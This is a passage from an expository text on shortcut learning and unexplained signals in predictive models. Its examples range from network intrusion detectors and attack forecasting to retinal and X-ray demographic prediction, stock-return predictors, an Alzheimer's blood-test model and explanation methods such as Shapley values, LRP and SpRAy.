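Trustee showed that two measurements each separated Heartbleed from other traffic almost perfectly. One was the size of the server's largest reply, which the attack itself increases by making the server send back more data than it should. The other was the total time between the server's packets, which was very long in the recordings because the people who staged the attacks had never closed the connection between messages.

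Jacobs and colleagues staged 1,000 new attacks with the same software, but closed each connection once the server had sent its data. The detector missed all 1,000, even though the replies were still unusually large, which is a genuine sign of the attack. The model had also come to depend on the connection staying open, which was a habit of the people who made the recordings.

They applied Trustee to seven published models in all, most of them for network security, and found confirmed or possible problems in every one. They chose models with public code and data, so the seven are not a random sample. Confirming the problems took considerable expertise, because Trustee can show that a model uses byte 49, for example, but a person has to know what that byte contains.

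### Attacks that nobody recorded

Records of real attacks can also be misleading, because an attack enters a database only if someone finds out about it. If patrols are common in the north of a country and rare in the south, more of the attacks in the south may go unrecorded.

| District | Actual attacks | Share recorded | Recorded attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| South | 40 | 30% | 12 |

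A model trained on these records will rate the north as more dangerous, although the south has twice as many attacks. The model will also do well in tests on held-out records because the same patrols produced them. If a commander responds by moving patrols from south to north, the share of attacks recorded might become 100% in the north and 15% in the south. The database would then show 20 attacks in the north and 6 in the south. The north would appear more than three times as dangerous as the south, up from one and a half times, even though the actual number of attacks had not changed.

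Databases built from news reports have a similar problem. They are more likely to include an attack near a city with reporters and good telephone service than one in a remote valley. In a model trained on this data, mobile phone coverage might then predict attacks. If insurgents destroyed a telephone mast, the number of recorded attacks in the area could fall while the real number rose.

The carbon dioxide detected before attacks could also come from the army's own vehicles. More patrols on a road would raise the level of the gas and also lead soldiers to find more roadside bombs, so the gas would be a proxy for how hard the army was looking. But insurgents also ambush patrols, and the patrols would be part of the cause of those attacks. Sending patrols elsewhere would prevent some ambushes, but the roadside bombs would still be there and soldiers would not find them.

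Matching could help, as it did with the X-rays. If analysts compare only days with the same number of patrols on the same road, a signal that merely reflects patrols should lose its predictive value. But matching can't reveal attacks that nobody recorded. To find those, analysts need a source that doesn't depend on patrols, such as hospital records of blast injuries, although these would miss people who died on the spot or never reached a hospital.

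### New places and new decisions

A scanner, a file format or a clerk's way of filling in blanks can stay the same for years at one site. A model that relies on one of these will keep performing well there but fail at a site where it is different. Badgeley and colleagues mention that in their earlier work on data from several hospitals, a model learned to recognise the hospital and used this to predict disease. Its accuracy was inconsistent at new hospitals.

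A pattern that comes from past decisions can still hold in a new place, because professionals elsewhere often follow the same guidelines. It fails when professionals start deciding differently, even if the place and the equipment stay the same.

| Change | Model that recognises the scanner | Model that learned the asthma pattern |
|---|---|---|
| New hospital with different scanners but the same treatment habits | Fails | Still predicts deaths correctly |
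| Same hospital and scanners, but fewer asthma patients get intensive care | Still works | Fails |

Some signals can fail in both ways. A priority mark on an X-ray order depends on a doctor's judgement and on the hospital's ordering system. Patrol records depend on where commanders send soldiers and on how soldiers file reports.

A test at a new site can therefore expose the scanner problem before anyone relies on the model, but it may not expose the asthma problem, because treatment decisions may change only when people start using the forecasts. In the invented hospital, sending asthma patients home would raise their death rate from 6.5% to at least 20%. If developers then retrained the model on the new records, it would predict a high risk for asthma patients, and doctors would send them back to intensive care. Their death rate would fall again, and the next retrained model would predict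 a low risk.

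## Accurate signals that people cannot see or explain

A hip X-ray model that relies on which scanner took the image can fail at a hospital with different scanners. Other models, including one that uses photographs of the eye and one that uses chest X-rays, keep working in new places even though nobody knows what patterns they rely on.

### Telling men from women by the retina

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a neural network could distinguish men from women, with an AUROC of 0.97, using photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors take these photographs to check for disease and don't normally expect them to reveal a patient's sex.

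The photographs came from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and EyePACS, an American eye-screening programme, according to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*. The network also estimated people's ages with an average error of 3.26 years. It was much worse at recognising smokers, with an AUROC of 0.71.

Sex is a good subject for such a test because it doesn't depend on doctors' decisions. A hospital may send patients with suspected fractures to one scanner, but a health study has little reason to photograph men and women differently.

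Two years later, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the result. Two attempts followed. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) used software that lets people build a model without programming. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) used pictures from a mixed group of hospital patients.

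| Study | Photographs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | UK Biobank and EyePACS | 0.97 |
| Korot and colleagues | 175,825 from UK Biobank | 0.93 |
| Munk and colleagues | 135,667 from hospital patients | 0.80 |

*Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that the accuracy of Korot and colleagues' model fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from outside UK Biobank. The paper's error rates imply that about 54% of these photographs showed the more common sex, so the model still did far better than always guessing that sex. Its accuracy may have fallen because many of the hospital patients photographed had eye diseases that change the retina.

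Researchers can explain part of the signal. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work by the same team, which measured features eye doctors already knew about. Women's retinas reflected more green and blue light, their optic discs (where the nerve leaves the eye) were more oval, and one artery ran closer to the centre of vision. A simple model using these and similar measurements had an AUROC of 0.779 in young adults. The networks in the first two studies scored well above that, though on different people.

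Other researchers tried to find the rest by mapping which parts of a picture affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the centre of vision in Korot and colleagues' study and the optic disc in Munk and colleagues' study. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) cites a third network, designed to be easier to interpret, in which the optic disc gave evidence mostly for men and the area around the centre of vision mostly for women. These locations don't explain the predictions by themselves, because a network could be using the colour, shape or texture of whatever is there. The Kumejima study that reports Poplin's figures still describes the responsible features as elusive.

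### Recognising race in X-rays

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that standard neural networks could identify a patient's race very accurately from medical images. Radiologists had generally believed that such images do not reveal race. The study used patients' self-reported race and treated race as a social category, not a biological one.

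Researchers trained models on large collections of chest X-rays from American hospitals and tested them on collections from other hospitals, then did the same with other kinds of image. On outside data, the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms. Human radiologists do no better than chance, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*.

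The models may have used a proxy for race, such as body weight or a disease more common in one group. Gichoya and colleagues first tested this by trying to predict race from the suspected proxies without the image.

| Suspected proxy | AUROC without the image |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Recorded diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

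They then tested the image models on patients who were alike in one of these respects. The AUROC stayed between 0.92 and 0.99 among patients with a similar body mass index, and between 0.91 and 0.95 among patients whose X-rays showed no disease. By contrast, the hip fracture model's AUROC had dropped to 0.52 when Badgeley and colleagues matched patients in this way. The race models also kept working when the researchers trained them on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment, so differences between scanners can't fully explain their accuracy.

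The signal remained detectable in severely degraded images. Removing the brightest areas, including bone, left an AUROC of about 0.95 for identifying Black patients. Reducing the X-rays to 160 by 160 pixels left it above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the models did better than guessing. They also did well on images filtered to keep only fine detail, in which a person could no longer make out any anatomy. Blurring lowered the AUROC more, to between 0.64 and 0.72.

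Gichoya and colleagues could not identify any feature that explained the result, though they thought a combination of features might be partly responsible. Many faint differences can add up to a strong signal. If each one follows a bell curve and is independent of the others, then

z(all n differences together) = √n × z(one difference)

where z is the point on the standard bell curve that matches the AUROC. An AUROC of 0.55, like that of body mass index, gives a z of 0.1257. An AUROC of 0.95 gives 1.645. The number of differences needed is therefore (1.645/0.1257)², or about 170. If an X-ray contained that many, there would be no single feature to find.

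Another of their results doesn't fit this explanation well. In most cases, one ninth of an X-ray was almost as useful to the models as the whole. If 170 independent differences were spread evenly over the X-ray, a ninth of it would contain about 19 of them, and a model using those would have an AUROC of only 0.71. It seems more likely that much the same information is present all over the X-ray, as it would be if it came from the texture of the tissue or from how a machine processed the image.

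Jabbour and colleagues had earlier found a much weaker signal. They tried to predict race and other traits from 1,296 chest X-rays at one institution and got an AUROC of 0.66. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that the training method weakened the result, because Jabbour's team trained most of the network on other collections and adjusted only the last layers. Gichoya's team couldn't check this because they did not have access to the X-rays.

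### What researchers have since found in other images

The race signal may differ from one kind of image to another. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined ultrasound videos of the heart. Models predicted age and sex accurately, including at another institution. They predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not generalise well. The experiments suggested that the models predicted race from other traits that differ between racial groups in the data.

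In 2025, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reported that neural networks could predict race very accurately from MRI scans of the heart. The networks relied most on areas outside the heart, such as the fat under the skin, and on image artefacts (distortions introduced by scanning). Accuracy stayed high when the heart was removed from the images, but fell when the images were cropped tightly around it.

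This narrows down where the signal might come from but doesn't identify the source. The thickness of fat under the skin could also differ between groups at another hospital, so a signal based on it might still work there. An artefact, which might come from the scanner or from how the patient lay and breathed, would be less reliable elsewhere. The result also can't be applied directly to chest X-rays, where Gichoya and colleagues found the signal in nearly every part of the image.

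*Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can predict patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, without images. Vital sign readings depend on the instruments as well as the patient's health, and devices that measure blood oxygen through the skin can be less accurate on darker skin.

A model trained to find disease could pick up a patient's race without its developers noticing, and then make more errors for one group than for another. Gichoya and colleagues consider this an enormous risk in using such models for medical imaging.

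The retina and race models had an easier task than a model that forecasts attacks, because the answer already existed when the image was taken, researchers had tens of thousands of cases to check, and patients were not trying to hide anything.

### Infant mortality and failing states

In 1994, the American government set up the State Failure Task Force, a group of academics who consulted for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). They wanted to predict when a government would lose the power to keep order, as happens in civil wars, revolutions, genocides and some regime changes.

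The group collected hundreds of demographic, economic, political and environmental measures for each country in each year from 1955 onwards. Experts classified each country in each year as stable or unstable, and the group searched for measures that were associated with instability. Its three main indicators were democracy and openness to trade, which are unsurprising, and infant mortality, the share of babies who die before their first birthday.

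The usual interpretation is that infant mortality is a proxy for how well a country is governed, since infant deaths themselves are unlikely to cause revolutions. Keeping babies alive takes clean water, food, vaccines, trained midwives and roads that reach the villages. A government that can't provide these may also struggle to pay its soldiers or settle disputes. Average income can be a worse guide, because a country can earn a lot from oil while most of its people get none of the money.

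If this interpretation is right, the indicator should fail when, for example, a foreign charity vaccinates every child in a country whose government is collapsing. Infant mortality would fall, but the danger of civil war would not. The interpretation is also hard to distinguish from other explanations, because poverty and past wars raise infant mortality too and could make a new war more likely even under a competent government.

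Poor countries often lack complete registers of births and deaths, so statisticians estimate the rate from surveys and may revise it years later. These revisions could cause leakage, because a revised figure for 1990 could reflect a war that began in 1992.

King and Zeng (2001) published the first independent academic evaluation of the group's work in *Improving Forecasts of State Failure*. They found methodological errors that made the group's forecast probabilities too high, exaggerated how well its forecasts performed, and biased its conclusions about causes in unpredictable directions.

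Estimated probabilities of failure can be too high when researchers compare all the failures with only a sample of the quiet years. Suppose 100 of 5,000 yearly country records end in failure, a base rate of 2%. To save work, researchers keep all 100 failures but only 300 of the 4,900 quiet records. A model based on infant mortality flags 67 of the failures and a third of the quiet records.

| | Failures with a warning | Quiet records with a warning | Precision |
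|---|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 67 of 100 | 100 of 300 | 40% |
| In all records | 67 of 100 | 1,633 of 4,900 | 4% |

Someone who read the 40% as a real probability would expect ten times too many failures. The correction multiplies the odds by the ratio of the real base-rate odds to the sample's:

(0.02/0.98) / (0.25/0.75) = 0.061

The odds of 67 to 100 fall to about 0.041, a probability of 4%. King and Zeng say their own corrections to the group's forecasts have a very large effect but are easy to make.

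A correction like this lowers every probability but leaves the countries in the same order, so infant mortality could still help identify the countries at greatest risk, even if the stated risks were much too high. The bias in the causal conclusions is a bigger problem for the idea that bad government explains the pattern, because it makes the group's analysis weak evidence for any particular cause.

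King and Zeng also praised the data as the best anyone had collected on state failure. They reanalysed it with better statistical methods and produced significantly better forecasts than even the corrected versions of the group's models did. They still called such forecasting highly uncertain.

The group continued as the Political Instability Task Force. A working paper from the Council on Foreign Relations describes the task force's system as an attempt to anticipate serious instability two years ahead. The Pardee Center's *Social Organization* explains that International Futures, a long-range forecasting model, uses the same three main indicators. Other forecasters thus found infant mortality useful enough to adopt, but their use of it doesn't independently confirm the indicator, because they took it from the original project.

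### Do patterns with an explanation last longer?

Infant mortality is easier to trust as a predictor of state failure because it has a plausible explanation involving government. State failures are so rare that it is hard to test whether such explanations make a pattern more reliable. Finance has far more data, and researchers have published many patterns with explanations.

A stock-return predictor is a fact about companies, such as how fast they are investing, that has been followed by higher or lower returns on their shares. To measure its strength, researchers typically rank companies by it, buy shares at one end of the ranking, and bet against those at the other. If the predictor works, the combination earns money.

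*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) tracked 97 published predictors of stock returns. Compared with the original data, returns were 26% lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A predictor that earned 1% a month in the original data would earn 0.74% a month before publication and 0.42% afterwards.

Data mining, in which researchers search until they find a match by chance, could explain at most the first decline. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further decline of 32 percentage points to investors who learned about the predictors and traded on them. When investors buy shares with high predicted returns, they raise the price, which leaves less profit for later buyers.

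Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, compared published predictors with ones a computer had found without any theory. They mechanically combined 242 items, almost all from company accounts, into 29,315 candidate predictors. Each candidate was either one item divided by another or the change in one item divided by the earlier value of another.

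For each published predictor, the researchers used the same years of data as the original study and kept every candidate with a t-statistic above 2 or below -2. The t-statistic is the average return divided by its standard error, and a useless candidate passes this test about 5% of the time. Luck alone would have produced about 1,300 to 1,500 passes, but about 6,000 candidates passed, so most of them probably contained real information.

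They then scaled every predictor to a return of 1% a month in the original data and compared the returns in later years. The published predictors kept 53% of their original return and the mined ones kept 51%, so academic research and peer review added 0.02 percentage points a month.

The mechanical search also found ideas before academics published them. The strongest candidates in data from 1963 to 1980 involved themes such as investment, new share issues, and inventories, most of which became well known in finance much later. On average, these candidates' returns did not decline from 1981 to 2004, but after 2004 they were about 40% of the original level.

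The same method fails with irrelevant data. Chen and colleagues formed 3,160 portfolios based on the letters in companies' ticker symbols, the short codes that identify shares on an exchange. The 5% that performed best in the original years earned roughly nothing afterwards. Searching without a theory worked on company accounts because accounts contain information about companies, and people used that knowledge when they chose what to search.

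### Explanations that predicted the wrong thing

Chen and colleagues also sorted 173 published predictors by the explanation in the original paper. The papers attributed 105 to mispricing, meaning that investors had made a mistake, and 34 to risk, meaning that the shares returned more because they were riskier to own. The other 34 papers gave no clear explanation or left the question open. In one of these, Banz found in 1981 that a company's size predicted its returns, but wrote that "it is not at all clear why."

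Explanations based on risk provide the more informative test because they imply that a pattern should last. Investors who earn extra returns for accepting a risk should still demand them after reading about the pattern, whereas a pattern caused by a mistake may disappear once people notice it.

The predictors attributed to risk lost 66% of their returns after the original data ended, compared with 43% for all the others. The difference of 23 percentage points has a standard error of about 15, so it could be due to chance. But the risk predictors' returns clearly did not hold steady, although their explanations implied that they should. The predictors without a clear explanation did slightly better than their data-mined counterparts.

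One objection to this comparison is that researchers may find a pattern first and explain it later. An explanation written to fit a known result has not been tested, so it isn't surprising that it adds little. The comparison is therefore evidence against explanations as they appeared in finance journals between 1973 and 2016. It does not show that an explanation would be worthless if someone had used it to predict a new result correctly.

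### How far this applies to attacks

Finance has unusually plentiful data, with decades of monthly returns for thousands of companies, but individual predictors are still hard to judge. Chen and colleagues put the typical monthly variation in a predictor's return at 3.5 percentage points, so the standard error of a 60-month average is 3.5/√60, or 0.45 points. Five years of data would not reliably reveal a fall in a predictor's return from 1% a month to 0.5%. Chen and colleagues could draw firm conclusions only because they averaged over many predictors.

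An analyst with one odd signal and a few dozen attacks can't do this. Their problem may be closer to predicting the whole stock market, which has only one return each month. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a working paper by Goyal, Welch and Zafirov that examined 46 variables academics had studied for this purpose and found that many did not hold up.

It is also unclear whether atmospheric measurements are more like company accounts or ticker symbols. Accounts had long proved useful before anyone searched 29,000 ratios. Carbon dioxide has no such record with attacks, so an unexplained match between the two deserves less trust than an unexplained accounting ratio.

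Investors can also spread their money over hundreds of weak predictors, so they lose little if one fails. But a commander who moves troops because of a single signal may leave another town unprotected.

Predictors of insurgent activity probably also weaken after publication, though for a different reason. Traders weaken a predictor by using it, while insurgents could weaken one by learning about it and changing their habits. If they knew that an army was measuring exhaust, they could leave their trucks behind, or even run engines somewhere else to cause a false alarm. A signal that nobody understands may at least be harder to evade on purpose.

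### From a blood test to a hypothesis about Alzheimer's disease

An explanation is more useful when it leads to a new test. In January 2026, the AI company Goodfire published a medical example. It had studied how Pleiades, a model built by the company Prima Mente, recognised Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample.

Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion adjustable settings, on human DNA sequences and on methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Blood contains loose fragments of DNA from dead cells, and a second network combined Pleiades's output for the fragments in each person's blood to predict whether that person had Alzheimer's. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* reports that Prima Mente wanted to know which of the many possible signals the model was using before paying for laboratory experiments.

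Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation, so Goodfire expected the model to rely on them. Its researchers split the model's internal activity into separate components and calculated how much each one contributed to the diagnosis. But Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that nine components accounted for most of the performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments.

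Fragment length depends partly on how DNA is packaged in the cell. The DNA winds around clusters of protein, and when a cell dies, enzymes tend to cut it between the clusters. A common fragment length is about 167 base pairs, the units of DNA length. Shorter fragments may indicate that the packaging has changed, and other researchers already study them to detect cancer.

Goodfire then built a much simpler model to test the idea:

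1. It calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median, for each of 354 regions of DNA. This gave 2,478 candidate measurements.
2. It picked measurements on 100 random resamplings of the training data and kept the 11 that came up at least 90 times.
3. It fitted a logistic regression with those 11 measurements.
4. It tested the result on 25 people from a separate study, whose ages, diagnoses and blood samples differed from those in the training data.

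It built similar models from the signals that earlier researchers had proposed.

| Model | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The confidence intervals are so wide that fragment length might be only slightly better than guessing. They also overlap heavily, so the test doesn't show that fragment length works better than methylation. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.08. The training data covered only 81 people and 2,478 candidate measurements, so some measurements could easily have matched the diagnosis by chance.

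The final model did no better than guessing on people with Parkinson's disease, with an AUROC of 0.51. Goodfire takes this to mean that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a model that failed on data from a different study would get the same score.

Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how staff collected the samples rather than the disease. It is less cautious on its *Life Sciences* page, where it calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from examining the inner workings of a model of this kind. Goodfire sells this type of analysis, and its evidence comes from its own work with Prima Mente. It says validation in larger groups is underway but reports no confirmation by an independent team.

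The result is still easier to check than the sex signal in the retina or the race signal in X-rays, because another laboratory could test it without Pleiades. It could collect blood from new patients and healthy people of the same age, store and process all the samples the same way, and measure whether the 11 fragment lengths differ as Goodfire's model predicts.

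## What explanation methods can and cannot show

Goodfire had to study the internal activity of Pleiades to learn that it relied on the length of DNA fragments. Developers usually start with simpler methods, which need only a model's inputs and outputs and give each input a score, called feature importance, for how much it matters. These scores can show that a forecast depends on carbon dioxide, but not whether the gas has anything to do with attacks.

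### Shuffling one input at a time

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs when one input stops carrying information. The developer puts the values of that input in random order, leaves everything else alone, and runs the same model again without retraining it:

importance of an input = average error after shuffling − average error before shuffling

Suppose insurgents attack 60 times each month from March to August and 40 times each month for the rest of the year. The carbon dioxide level is always above its yearly average from March to August and below it in the other months. Let m be +1 from March to August and −1 otherwise, and let c be +1 when the carbon dioxide level is above its average and −1 when it is below. Four different models then forecast the number of attacks perfectly.

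| Model | Forecast | Importance of month | Importance of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 + 10m | 200 | 0 |
| B | 50 + 10c | 0 | 200 |
| C | 50 + 5m + 5c | 50 | 50 |
| D | 50 + 20m − 10c | 800 | 200 |

The scores are in squared attacks. Shuffling gives about half the months the wrong value. Model A's forecast for each of those months is then off by 20 attacks, a squared error of 400, so the average over all months is about 200.

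Model A uses only the month and model B uses only the gas, so each model assigns all the importance to a different input. Model C uses both, and each has an importance score only a quarter as high as the month's score in model A. A developer who discarded every input with a score below 100 would remove both from model C, and its forecast would then be 50 all year.

The scores for model D depend on cases that never occurred. Shuffling creates busy months with little carbon dioxide, for which the model forecasts 80 attacks. The records contain nothing to check that forecast against.

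Developers should also calculate the scores on held-out data, because a useless input can look important on the training cases.

### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

Shapley values explain a single forecast instead of the average error. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the gap between this month's forecast and the average forecast. In a busy month, the forecast is 60 attacks and the average is 50, so the gap is 10 attacks.

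With two inputs, the month's share is

φ(month) = ½ × [v(month) − v(nothing)] + ½ × [v(month and gas) − v(gas)]

where v is the average forecast when the model receives the real values of only the inputs in brackets. The formula averages what the month adds when it arrives first and what it adds when it arrives after the gas. With n inputs it becomes

φ(j) = sum, over every set S of the other inputs, of |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

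where |S| is the number of inputs in the set and 3!, for example, means 3 × 2 × 1. With 20 inputs there are more than half a million sets for each input, so programs usually estimate the result from a sample.

Programs also have to fill in the values that the model doesn't receive. Some draw them at random from all the records, while others draw only from records that match the known values. The choice changes the answer for a busy month.

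| Model | Random filling: month, carbon dioxide | Matched filling: month, carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |
| B | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |
| C | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| D | 20, −10 | 5, 5 |

With matched filling, the gas gets half the credit even in model A, which doesn't use it, because the half of the year can be worked out from the gas level in these records. With random filling, the values describe the formula accurately, but in model D they make the gas look like a sign of safety.

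Neither random nor matched filling reveals that the season drives the attacks, because all the scores come from the model and from records in which carbon dioxide is always high in the busy months. Random filling, unlike matched filling, does help predict whether and how each model would fail elsewhere. In a country where carbon dioxide is high in the quiet months, model A would still be right, but model B would forecast 40 attacks in busy months and 60 in quiet ones, and model D would forecast 80 and 20.

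Scores can also reveal an input that nobody should have used, if the reader knows where that input came from. *A Systematic Terrorism Prediction Framework Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Portsmouth, applied both methods to models trained on the Global Terrorism Database. The models classified which group had carried out an attack, whether it was a suicide attack and what kind of target it had. Several had an AUROC above 0.90. The explanations showed that the models consistently relied on fatalities, among other inputs.

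In a forecast of future attacks, using the number of deaths as an input would be leakage, because that number is known only after the attack. The thesis acknowledges that its data include facts recorded after the event, but the importance scores alone don't show whether an input would be available when the forecast is made.

The thesis also tested Anchors, a method that explains a forecast with an if-then rule. A rule is reliable if the model nearly always gives the same answer when the rule's conditions hold, whatever the other inputs are. The thesis found a trade-off between how reliable a rule is and how many cases it covers. Even a perfectly reliable rule would only predict the model's answer, which may be wrong.

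### How heatmaps exposed the horse tag

A photograph has too many pixels for a table of scores, so researchers show each pixel's influence as a colour on a heatmap. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching his trainer's reactions.

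LRP starts with the model's output, such as its score for "horse", and passes it backwards through the layers. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

R(i) = sum, over all units j that i feeds into, of [z(i,j) / sum of all contributions to j] × R(j)

Here R is a unit's relevance and z(i,j) is what unit i contributed to unit j. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. At the end, the pixels' relevances add up to the original score.

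Lapuschkin and colleagues compared an older type of image classifier, which summarises small patterns of light and dark, with a deep neural network on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The two were almost equally good at finding horses, scoring 80.5 and 81.6 out of 100. But in one picture, the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the copyright tag in the corner.

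About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of a picture, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The neural network's answer hardly changed when they removed the tag. These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmap, which had only suggested where to look.

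Checking heatmaps one at a time is slow, so they developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to sort them:

1. Make a relevance map for every picture of interest, such as all the horses.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Build a similarity graph by linking each map to the ones most like it. Delzer and Bender give a common formula for the strength of a link, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two maps and σ sets how quickly similarity fades. Identical maps get 1, maps one σ apart get 0.61, and maps three σ apart get 0.01.
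4. Divide the graph into clusters that have strong links inside them and weak links between them. The calculation produces a list of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large jump after the fourth, for example, suggests four clusters.
5. Inspect pictures from each cluster and decide whether the model is using a valid cue.

The horse pictures fell into four clusters. In one, the classifier used the horse and rider. In another, it used wooden hurdles and other surroundings of equestrian sport. In the remaining two, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones, it used the tag.

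SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled in the edges by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures, this usually produced a plain blue strip, which the network had learned to use. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object and missed the shortcut.

Analysts could cluster attack warnings in a similar way, using each warning's Shapley values as its relevance map. The clusters might show that some warnings depend on the season and others on carbon dioxide. Judging these clusters would be much harder than recognizing that a copyright tag isn't part of a horse, because nobody can tell by looking at a carbon dioxide reading whether it belongs in a forecast of attacks.

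### When the cue is rare or hard to see

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under harder conditions. They used five collections of pictures, four of them in two versions, for nine in all. In one collection, the model had to recognise smiling faces, which usually had a bolder watermark in the corner than the other faces. Each of the eight altered versions had 1,000 pictures for training and checking the model, with only ten in the rarest group, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark.

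SpRAy produced usable groups for five of the nine versions. It worked almost perfectly when the cue was the brightness of a plain background. In one version of the smiling faces, it put 30 pictures in the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only six of them belonged there. When the cue was a person's gender, it found no usable groups.

Some of these failures may have been discoveries. In pictures of tissue from two hospitals, the researchers were looking for a difference in colour, but SpRAy picked out a few pictures with a black bar across them. The bar appeared only in pictures of healthy tissue, so the model could have been using it, but Delzer and Bender did not test this.

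The researchers' own knowledge of the cue helped them a lot, which is more worrying for anyone facing an unknown one. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so they drew the boundaries by hand after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't know what the cue was, or whether there was one, could have got the same results. However, a cue in ten pictures out of 1,000 is much harder to find than a tag on a fifth of all horse pictures.

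They also compared ways to repair the models. One gives extra weight to whichever group the model performs worst on. Another penalises the model for reacting to the cue. A third, called counterfactual knowledge distillation, changes each picture just enough to flip the model's answer. An expert then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered picture goes into the training data with its original label.

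The table gives the average accuracy across the groups for four of the nine versions. For methods that need the groups, the results assume they are known in advance.

| Task and misleading cue | No repair | Weight on worst group | Penalty for using the cue | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square, by background | 51.1% | 61.3% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling or not, by watermark | 51.3% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
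| Blond or not, by gender | 72.7% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer or healthy tissue, by hospital | 75.4% | 81.0% | 75.1% | 75.4% |

The altered pictures gave the best result in six of the nine versions, and this method doesn't require anyone to identify the groups first. But Bender had helped to introduce the method in 2023, and the "expert" in these tests was a second model trained on balanced data, which a developer who didn't know about the shortcut wouldn't have. The penalty requires information about which pictures contain the cue. When SpRAy supplied that information for the smiling faces, accuracy was 57.0% instead of 68.7%.

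Heatmap methods can also disagree about the same model. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that played Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out a wall of bricks. The network learned to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall and send the ball through it. LRP gave the tunnel more and more relevance during training. Sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, gave it none.

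The methods answer different questions, so both maps can be correct. Lapuschkin and colleagues prefer LRP partly because its maps match the strategy that people can see in the game. This is reasonable when the strategy is visible, but it would be a poor standard for an unexplained signal, because people would favour maps that fit their expectations. Delzer and Bender found that clear-looking heatmaps did not necessarily lead to useful clusters, and that some unclear ones did.

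To test a map meant to show which parts of a picture a model relied on, a developer can replace the model's trained settings with random numbers and make the map again. This check doesn't require anyone to judge whether the map looks right. If the map hardly changes, it can't have shown what the model learned, and may only have traced the outlines in the picture.

### Describing the cue in words

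Two recent projects use language models to describe what a classifier relies on, so that people don't have to interpret thousands of maps. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) tried this with audio classifiers in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*. For each of five sounds (applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids), they trained one classifier on clips where the sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter, and one on clips without the other sound.

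They tested each classifier with and without the extra sound to find out which ones had learned a shortcut. The table gives recall, averaged over the target sound and all the others.

| Target and extra sound | Extra sound present | Extra sound absent | Learned the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Yes |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Yes |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Yes |
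| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Yes |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | No |

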